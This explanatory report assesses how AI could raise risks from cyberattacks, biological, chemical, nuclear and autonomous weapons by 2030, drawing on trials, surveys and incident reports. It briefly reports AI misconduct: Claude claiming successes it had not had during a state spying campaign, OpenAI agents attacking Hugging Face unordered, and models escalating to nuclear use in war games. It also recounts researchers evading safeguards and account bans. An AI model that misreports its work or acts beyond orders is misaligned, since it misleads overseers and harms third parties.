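The estimate could be too high because it assumes a constant risk. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to raise the danger mainly in the first three months after a model's release, before users have installed fixes, and find the longer-term effect unclear. But new models are now released every few months, so one dangerous period could run into the next.

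It could also be too high if AI doesn't give hackers this ability until late in the period. The study's summary says the median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, while the main text puts both a year later. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative. In mid-2026 they thought AI had not yet given hackers this ability, partly because Anthropic had not released Mythos publicly without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that a similarly capable open-weight model with no safeguards would do so.

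### SaferAI's models of ordinary attacks

Most cyberattacks are not worms. Murray and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, published models of nine other kinds of attack in December 2025, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to spying by leading states. Each model estimates the expected loss per year by multiplying four factors:

- the number of attackers
- how often each one attacks
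- the chance that an attack succeeds
- the damage from a successful attack.

Because the four factors multiply, losses would roughly double if AI raised each by 20 percent (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Raising each by 2.4 percent would increase losses by 10 percent, roughly enough to add $100 billion to businesses' losses over five years.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team linked each factor to AI systems' scores on two tests of hacking ability. For the model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited estimated these links in a two-round Delphi study. For the other eight models, the team had Claude play five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

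In seven of the nine models, expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in fraud by amateurs. Modeled losses were considerably higher still for an AI that could do every task in the two tests.

The two exceptions, where risk decreased, were spying by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues suggest that these decreases came partly from the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder attackers and often gave too narrow a range of outcomes. The simulated experts may also have underestimated the increases elsewhere. In the one model where the team could compare them with people, the people expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The team advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

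One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post explaining the method, objected that the four factors affect one another. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, while heavy losses push defenders to spend more. The commenter preferred asking experts directly about total damage. The team agreed that treating the factors as independent was a limitation, but replied that narrow questions make it easier to see why experts disagree. Both have a point, and the objection matters most for extreme losses, because a disaster would change how attackers and defenders behave.

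None of the nine models includes a self-spreading worm or gives the probability of a $100 billion attack. They are evidence that AI increases the total cost of ordinary attacks, but they provide little evidence about whether one attack could become a catastrophe.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

Anthropic published the clearest cases from 2025. Its August report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. If 17 victims had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the survey's threshold.

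In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had got into only a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although it sometimes claimed successes it had not had. Michael Sulmeyer, a former defence official, told Axios that it would be "a very small step" from there to having an AI pick out vulnerable hospitals and take them offline.

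In February 2026, Axios reported that Amazon researchers had found a Russian-speaking group using AI to plan, manage and carry out successful attacks on more than 600 network security devices. These attacks show that AI can help a group reach many targets, but the damage depends on what the attackers did once they were inside. Later in 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to.

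Attackers are also getting faster. The security firm CrowdStrike found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they compromised to others on the same network, 65 percent faster than in 2024, according to Axios. It is unclear how much of this speedup is due to AI.

None of these accounts reports damage near $1 billion. They show AI taking over more of the work, which is a reason to expect more attacks, but they don't yet show it causing losses on a new scale. The record is also incomplete, because a developer can see misuse of its own models but not what criminals do with an open-weight model on their own computers, and victims often don't disclose attacks.

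### More known flaws, and a weakness that everyone might share

By mid-November 2026, public databases had added more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in a year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

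If the share holds at 1.4 percent, attackers will have exploited about twice as many flaws as in 2025, because 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400, while 1.4 percent of the 2025 total is under 700. They may also exploit some flaws found late in the year only after the year ends. But many of the new entries exist because defenders found the flaws first and can fix them.

The risk of a catastrophe depends more on a few exceptional flaws than on the total number of flaws. In a preliminary count, Halstead and Righetti found about four cases between 2020 and 2024 in which attackers used the top grade of attack code on previously unknown flaws, and about five in 2025. They traced the code to the United States and its allies, commercial spyware firms and one prize-winning security researcher, not to amateurs. The rise is worrying, but the numbers are tiny and the count relied on an AI model's analysis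 that nobody has independently checked.

A flaw in cryptography would be the most widely shared weakness, because banks, governments and software makers rely on the same few methods to keep data secret and prove that messages are genuine. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack, found by an internal Claude model, on some of the mathematics behind methods meant to resist quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the new US standards, but it expects the attack to improve. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

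Separate, unpublished discoveries concern cryptography already in use. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), these discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The published attack gives little reason to raise the estimate for 2030. The unpublished discoveries might justify raising it, but outsiders can't judge how serious they are, and replacing cryptography across the world's computers takes years.

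### Which claim the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the claim that AI will add a total of more than $100 billion to global losses from cyberattacks by September 2030. Cybercrime already costs so much that a modest increase would add that amount, and seven of SaferAI's nine models show an increase even with the AI of 2025.

Worms could add to this total. In the GovAI survey, the experts' median estimate of expected worm damage rose from $15 billion to $67 billion a year if AI enabled moderately skilled hackers to write the attack code. The superforecasters' rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. AI would then add $100 billion in damage in about two years by the experts' estimates, or a little over four by the superforecasters'. But a small chance of enormous losses pulls such averages up, and Halstead and Righetti think the starting figures are implausibly high. Using their own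 model, they estimate an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm. The largest unknown is how much AI will save by helping defenders, which could offset some or all of the increase.

The chance that a single attack using AI will cost more than $100 billion is harder to judge, but it is probably below ten percent with pragmatic mitigations. The worm calculation gives a chance above ten percent only with the experts' higher forecasts, few safeguards and a fairly large share of worms causing nearly the maximum damage. Attacks on power, payments or shared suppliers add to the risk, but the only probability estimate for any of them is Lloyd's figure of once in 30 years. Someone who took that figure at face value would conclude that the chance is probably above ten percent, but the evidence for it is too weak to decide the question.

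The studies here offer almost no support for a ten percent chance that cyberattacks alone will kill more than a million people. They measure financial losses, the largest of which come from businesses that can't operate. To kill that many people, an attack would probably have to leave tens of millions without power, water or medical care for weeks, while repair crews and other countries failed to restore these services.

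## Whether AI removes the barriers to biological weapons

A contagious disease is a more plausible way to kill a million people than a cyberattack, because it can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped. Yet terrorists killed only nine people with biological weapons from 1970 to 2019, according to a count cited by Righetti, and five of those deaths came from letters posted in the United States in 2001. Several barriers explain the low number, and AI could lower some of them much more than others.

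| Barrier | What an attacker needs | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know what to make and how | A lot, since answering questions is what chatbots do best |
| Hands-on skill | To do delicate work and notice when it goes wrong | Some, through advice, but it can't practise for anyone |
| Materials | Supplies, equipment and somewhere to work | Little, beyond help with planning |
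| Scale | Enough of the weapon to harm many people | Little for a small group without a factory |
| Delivery | To release it effectively before anyone intervenes | Some, through planning |
| Intent | To want mass death | Little directly, though more people may try if success looks likely |

Righetti compares the 2001 anthrax letters with a US government estimate for an attack with a non-contagious agent that could kill more than 100,000 people. The larger attack would take about 20,000 times as much material, which probably puts it beyond a lone attacker. Starting an epidemic would take much less, so most research on AI and biological weapons is about whether AI could help someone make a virus.

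### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a laboratory trial whose result surprised most forecasters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, for which Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. From June to August 2025, they worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus.

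Seventy-six people, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which supplies to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2 percent). The risk ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

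By that interval, the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 17 percent if the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent. The trial makes it unlikely that AI tripled the success rate, but AI could have more than doubled it, left it unchanged, or greatly reduced it. The trial can't rule out the 2.25-fold gain implied by the median forecasts, although both groups did worse than forecasters expected.

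The interval is wide because so few people finished. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates it saw, a real doubling of the odds would have produced a statistically significant result only about 36 percent of the time, and a tripling 73 percent.

Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent of people succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, people with AI were more likely to reach the step. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this pooled analysis after seeing how few people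 had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

A real attacker might do better or worse than the participants. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so even the few who finished had not shown they could make a virus on their own. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, all of which the trial prohibited. Many participants also made limited use of the AI, and 40 percent of those who had it never showed it a picture of their work. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, says we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them.

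### Better results on a computer

On computer-based tasks, models of the same generation helped novices a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets the experts had attempted.

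The comparison with experts may understate their ability, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, so the result for those questions depends on very few people. A few participants also found test questions posted online. These problems make the exact figure doubtful, but they probably don't fully explain the fourfold gain.

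The lowest gain in this interval (2.63) is slightly larger than the highest in the Active Site trial's (2.62). The comparison is only rough because the two studies measured different things, but both used models from mid-2025, so better AI can't explain the gap. The gap suggests that people lose much of the benefit between getting an answer and completing an experiment. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study also lost some of it before that, since the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help.

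A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests that AI may also help with laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to complete a common, harmless procedure over three days. Three of the five with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

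The result after a second attempt is unclear. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three people without AI had succeeded by then, but their description adds up to only two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which a lone attacker couldn't count on. The pilot is more useful for showing how AI advice can fail in practice. When the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk while preparing the study, it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

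### What the 2025 models got wrong

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the research institute RAND published evidence that the advice given to the novices in the Active Site study was often bad. This counts against the explanation that the novices had good advice but lacked the skill to follow it.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on one core task, in which participants had to choose materials from a supplied set and decide on a method before starting any practical work. A good model should be able to help with those choices, because they require reasoning but no manual skill.

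| AI group, one core task | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Could have succeeded with the plan they used | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the practical step | 21% | 41% |

The original count was higher because many people asked for several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. So 27 of the 44 people who seemed to have failed in the lab for lack of skill would have failed at any skill level.

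Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. This makes the trial less reassuring, because bad advice protects us only until the next good model is released, while a lack of manual skill might protect us for years.

As a rough calculation, if better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan at the start, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If success rates on the other two core tasks stayed the same, and success on each task was independent of the others, the share completing all three would roughly double, from 5 to 11 percent, about four percentage points above the group with only the internet.

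The true effect could be smaller, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at practical work, or larger, if newer models also helped with the other tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the quality of advice and left future trials to test whether better advice leads more novices to succeed.

### How much protection hands-on skill provides

Much of the remaining disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. If making a biological weapon depends on this knowledge, most people will be unable to make one even with perfect written advice.

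The history of terrorism gives this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, time and members with graduate training in science. Its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths, although it later killed people with a chemical weapon. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly consider skill, rather than knowledge, the main barrier for many untrained people. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what competent work looks like.

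In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe skills of very different difficulty. Routine manual techniques take days or weeks to learn, while diagnosing an undocumented problem can take years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and even some teenagers learn the basics at home. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but believe the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills.

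The trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in fifteen completed all three core tasks. Basic skills are easier to learn than many people thought, but combining several of them is still hard.

The main question is whether a dangerous result requires expert judgement or only basic skill. Jia and colleagues say basic skill is enough, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. For good reason, they don't publish a demonstration, so outsiders can't check the claim. They work at SecureBio, as do several people who wrote the reanalysis and the computer-based study, so these three sources are less independent than they appear.

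AI may also be better at replacing expert judgement than manual skill. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the troubleshooting test. If AI can diagnose failures as well in a real laboratory, it could provide the knowledge that takes people longest to acquire, leaving them to learn the easier manual skills themselves. The 2025 trial is a reason not to assume that performance on a test will carry over to the laboratory.

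### Novices or trained scientists

The trials tested novices, but some researchers think help for trained scientists is more dangerous. Someone with a biology degree may be stuck on one problem and need only a good answer to it. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers, while a novice may follow bad advice for weeks. If so, AI would become useful to trained people first, and trials of novices would give a late warning.

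Past attackers also tended to have training. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme included trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

The main counterargument is that a small increase in what less-trained people can do could add many more potential attackers, because they far outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that about 20 million people have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with about 150,000 who have doctorates in laboratory biology. Righetti also argues that AI changes less for people who are already capable, because they could carry out an attack without it.

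That argument is weaker if AI helps experts carry out deadlier attacks than they otherwise could. Help for novices mostly makes attacks more frequent. In one of Righetti's scenarios, though, AI or other tools also help people identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.0 to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths nearly quadruple, from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

Neither laboratory study included trained biologists. The METR author wants researchers to start designing trials that do, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work would need closer supervision. Until such trials exist, a low success rate among novices shows little about the people most likely to get a dangerous amount of help.

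### Five cases from 2026

AI companies are starting to publish evidence about how scientists use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used its Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins. The company withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries.

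| Case | What the researcher sought | What the AI provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for risky virus research at a military institute | Safeguards blocked the first requests; Claude later helped edit research papers |
| 2 | Help planning risky virus research over several weeks | Mostly clerical help, from older and weaker models |
| 3 | A grant application for virus research | A complete draft in about an hour, from a strong model |
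| 4 | Help with toxin research that had a stated medical purpose | Research help, largely unblocked |
| 5 | Help redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Research help and progress reports, largely unblocked |

In all five cases, the researchers used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and the company banned the accounts when it found them. The researchers in the first case regained access within days. Anthropic says its safeguards let most of the toxin work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe and can't reliably detect a specialist's intent.

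The cases show that scientists working on sensitive research want American AI models enough to break the rules to get them, but not that anyone was trying to make a weapon. Anthropic says that the people involved are working scientists and that it does "not assert that they intended harm". The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina's description of the cases as work on biological weapons therefore goes beyond the evidence.

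In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious, saying that the military connection was concerning but that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

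Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, is even more cautious. He points out in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) that all of the pathogens are current public health threats and that armies, including America's, study diseases to protect their troops. Hiding from Anthropic could be a sign of a secret weapons programme, but it could also mean that scientists wanted the best available tools for their careers. To tell the difference, he would look at the researchers' publications, their institutions and funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

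Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber may be right about some of the cases, but outsiders can't check them using the report. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable. When it looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

None of the cases involved an untrained person working alone, like those the laboratory trial simulated, so they are better evidence for the worry about trained scientists. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence about its current models "is no longer certain". This is another reason not to treat the 2025 trial as evidence about the AI of late 2026.

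### From test results to a risk estimate

Even a perfect trial would measure only what people can do, and the risk also depends on how many of them would try. Righetti's model of epidemics started by a lone attacker or very small group connects the two. It multiplies five factors to get the yearly chance of an epidemic:

- the number of people in a group
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
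- the share who could also plan an attack without getting caught
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20 percent.

Multiplying that chance by a sixth factor, the number of deaths, gives the expected harm. The table gives Righetti's main estimates for today and for a future in which AI coaches people well in both the laboratory work and the planning. The last row is a rough calculation from these rounded figures.

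| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus: today; with AI coach | 20%; 40% | 1%; 11% | 0.1%; 1% |
| Could also carry out the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million: today; with AI coach | 0.3; 0.3 | 0.03; 0.06 | 0.01; 0.02 |
| Share of total risk: today; with AI coach | 74%; 21% | 19%; 60% | 6%; 18% |

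For people with doctorates today, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 gives about 20,000 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million capable people each year, this group would make about 0.006 attempts a year. Adding the other two groups brings the total to about 0.008. A fifth of that is about 0.16 percent, close to Righetti's published 0.15 percent. The same steps with the AI coach give about 1.1 percent, close to the published 1.0 percent.

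The last row helps explain why people disagree about novices and experts. On these figures, most of the risk today comes from trained biologists, but with an AI coach, most of it comes from graduates who could not have made a virus without that help.

Righetti would count AI as a laboratory coach if a trial showed that it raised the share of science graduates who could complete the whole laboratory process within three months by ten percentage points. Active Site ran a shorter and simpler test, and the success rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. Taken at face value, that result leaves the risk near 0.15 percent a year. But the trial's interval extends to a gain of nearly 11 points, so the trial can't quite exclude an effect as large as the one in Righetti's scenario.

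The estimate depends most on its assumption about how many people would try. Righetti assumes that a useful AI coach would double the willingness to try among everyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology, because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. Without that doubling, the risk with AI would be about 0.7 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent. So nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about motivation, which laboratory trials don't measure.

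Righetti lists the rate at which people become willing to attack among the factors with the weakest evidence. Superforecasters who reviewed the model thought the rate was somewhat higher than the model assumes. With the same laboratory results, tripling the number of willing people in every group would raise the risk with an AI coach to about 3 percent a year, or 14 percent over five years. Cutting the number to a third would lower the risk to less than 2 percent over five years.

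These estimates assume no new safeguards. With the Delphi panel's 43 percent reduction for safeguards, Righetti's estimate of 1.0 percent a year becomes just under 3 percent over five years. For the five-year risk to exceed ten percent, willing attackers would have to be nearly four times as common as Righetti assumes. The model leaves out states and larger groups, which have more resources and could add to the risk. But it assumes that AI is already a good coach, which nobody has yet shown in a laboratory.

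## Chemical, radiological, nuclear, explosive and autonomous weapons

Unlike a contagious disease, the other weapons in the survey's category can't multiply after an attacker uses them. Killing ten times as many people with chemicals or conventional bombs takes roughly ten times as much material, which AI can't supply. Nuclear weapons and very large drone fleets could kill a million people, but governments own all the nuclear weapons and nearly all the fleets of that size.

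### Chemical, radiological and explosive weapons

Past disasters show how much material mass killing requires.

| Event | Deaths | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Gas attacks in the First World War | About 90,000 | Several armies and over 100,000 tonnes of chemicals |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Up to 5,000 | A government's air force attacking a town |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | 168 | One truck bomb |
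| Beirut port explosion, 2020 | More than 200 | An accident with about 2,750 tonnes of stored chemicals |
| Goiânia, Brazil, 1987 | 4 | An accident with an abandoned medical radiation source |

The armies of the First World War used more than a tonne of chemicals for each person they killed. Later chemical weapons are far deadlier, and civilians have less protection than soldiers. But even if an attacker were a hundred times as efficient as those armies, killing a million people would take about 11,000 tonnes, far more than any terrorist group has made. That is roughly a seventh of all the chemical weapons that governments have declared under the international ban.

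Governments also control many of the materials. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors, and many countries license radiation sources and restrict the sale of ingredients for explosives. AI can design new chemicals, but someone still has to make them. In 2022, researchers at a drug company reported that their software had generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, but they didn't make any of them.

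The financial threshold is easier to reach. New York City's comptroller estimated that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the city $83 billion to $95 billion. The Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima nuclear accident cost about $190 billion, mostly for compensation and clean-up. A radiological attack that closed a major port or business district for a long time could therefore do great economic damage even if it killed few people. However, none of the 91 recorded attacks on the nuclear industry caused damage on this scale, and AI doesn't remove the guards, walls and safety systems that an attacker would face.

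Official assessments have mostly expected AI to help with knowledge and planning. A British government paper from 2023 judged that generative AI could help terrorists develop weapons, but that their dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks. The US Department of Homeland Security warned in 2024 that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill. Both assessments predate today's models. In the 2026 survey of security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 41 percent of those who answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the misuse of chemistry, compared with 64 percent for biology. Only 25 people answered that part.

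Some attackers have consulted chatbots. Police said the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning. Seven people had minor injuries, and the man fatally shot himself. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public. In May 2025, a bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Investigators said he had asked an AI program about explosives. Nobody has shown that either man would have failed without AI. If AI does help people like them, the likely result is more small attacks, which are serious but far below a threshold of a million deaths.

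### Whether AI could help someone obtain a nuclear weapon

A nuclear weapon can easily pass the threshold, but lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle to terrorists getting one. In the 1960s, the US government asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within about three years, they had a design that experts considered credible.

The harder part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material that fuels it. Producing this material takes large, expensive facilities, so a small group would have to steal it or persuade a government to hand it over. AI might help a thief plan, but it doesn't change the fact that little of the material is unguarded.

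A government that wanted its first nuclear weapon could get more help from AI, for example with engineering or hiding its purchases. It would still have to build the facilities, make the fissile material and decide to use the weapon, all before September 2030. Countries already close to a weapon have their own scientists, so AI would probably save them some time but not determine whether they succeed. New nuclear powers therefore probably contribute very little to the survey's 12 percent.

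### AI in nuclear warning and command

The larger nuclear risk comes from states that already have the weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of these nine states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them. AI could still influence those decisions by reporting an attack or recommending a response.

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. An alarm would then have only about a 1 percent chance of being genuine. An officer who knew only that the system was right on 99.99 percent of days might trust it far too much. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly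 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. An officer with only a few minutes to decide might not overrule a persuasive AI.

Practitioners share this worry. Of the 42 who answered the nuclear questions in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, 62 percent put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, and as many chose automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Half thought the risks of using AI in nuclear command outweighed the benefits, while 21 percent were positive. They feared an accidental war more than a deliberate one. Some worried that a weaker state would build a "dead hand", which would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack destroyed the leadership, and that it would malfunction.

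AI could also lower the risk. Respondents saw its clearest benefit in monitoring weapons and verifying treaties, and better information could help a leader recognise a false alarm. Nobody knows which effect will be larger by 2030.

If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, a figure chosen for illustration, it would be 4.9 percent over five years. If AI raised the yearly risk by a tenth, to 1.1 percent, the five-year risk would rise by about half a percentage point. If AI raised it by half, to 1.5 percent, the five-year risk would rise by 2.4 points. Starting from 0.5 percent a year, the same relative increases would add about 0.2 and 1.2 points.

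An accidental war may not belong in the survey's weapons category, since nobody is using AI as a weapon when a warning system misreads a flock of birds. The survey has a separate category for AI systems that fail because they are unreliable. Some panelists may still have counted nuclear accidents under weapons, because the category's name includes "mass harm".

### What AI models chose in war games

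Two studies from 2026 tested how AI models choose between restraint and nuclear escalation, and their results look very different.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against one another or copies of themselves, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

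| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with a threat of all-out nuclear attack or worse | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when losing. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear moves, which include threats.

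GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games, but in all of its games with a time limit. A model that seems cautious in one test may therefore be reckless in another.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. About half the scenarios concerned a crisis or conflict, and the model had to choose one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. In these scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, while threats made up 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

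Part of the gap between the studies arises because Payne counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and the average game had about 16 turns. A 2 percent chance on each turn would produce nuclear use in about 28 percent of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rates in the table would require a chance of roughly 6 to 12 percent per turn, so the models were still several times as aggressive in Payne's games, perhaps because they faced a hostile rival turn after turn and could lose.

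Neither study is fully realistic. Payne's models acted as leaders, whereas governments are more likely to use AI for analysis and advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the scholar Emery that abstract, computer-assisted war games encourage escalation because they hide the human and ethical consequences of a conflict. If so, Payne's results may be due to the game as much as the models. Jensen and colleagues used a single multiple-choice question, which left out ordinary options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. They also had no human answers for comparison, and people might threaten nuclear force in some of those scenarios too. But in an earlier US–China war game without nuclear options, which Jensen and colleagues review, AI models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

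The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five repetitions of an escalation question only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, but only 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

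These results are a good reason not to let AI models make nuclear decisions and to check their advice carefully. We can't use them to estimate how likely a nuclear war is, because that depends on how much leaders rely on such advice, and because the models in both studies are older than the best ones available now.

### Autonomous weapons on the battlefield

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human intervention. Most drones in today's wars don't meet this definition, because a person steers them or approves the target. Armies also use AI to find targets for people to attack, which can speed up killing without making the weapon autonomous.

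Fully autonomous attacks seem to be rare so far. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but not yet in large numbers, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East among the places where the use of such drones is causing alarm. Such attacks are hard to count because the same drone may have a human pilot one day and choose its own target the next, and the wreckage looks the same either way.

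### Whether swarms could become weapons of mass killing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that small autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. A few people could launch a million drones that each find their own target, without needing a person to fire each one, as rifles do. The drones could be cheap and could pick out victims by age, sex or ethnicity. They would also leave buildings intact, so an attacker might see less reason to hold back than with a nuclear weapon.

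In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers murdered at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days, mostly with simple weapons, but the organisers needed huge numbers of people to take part. Autonomous weapons could let a government commit mass murder without persuading or forcing so many people to help.

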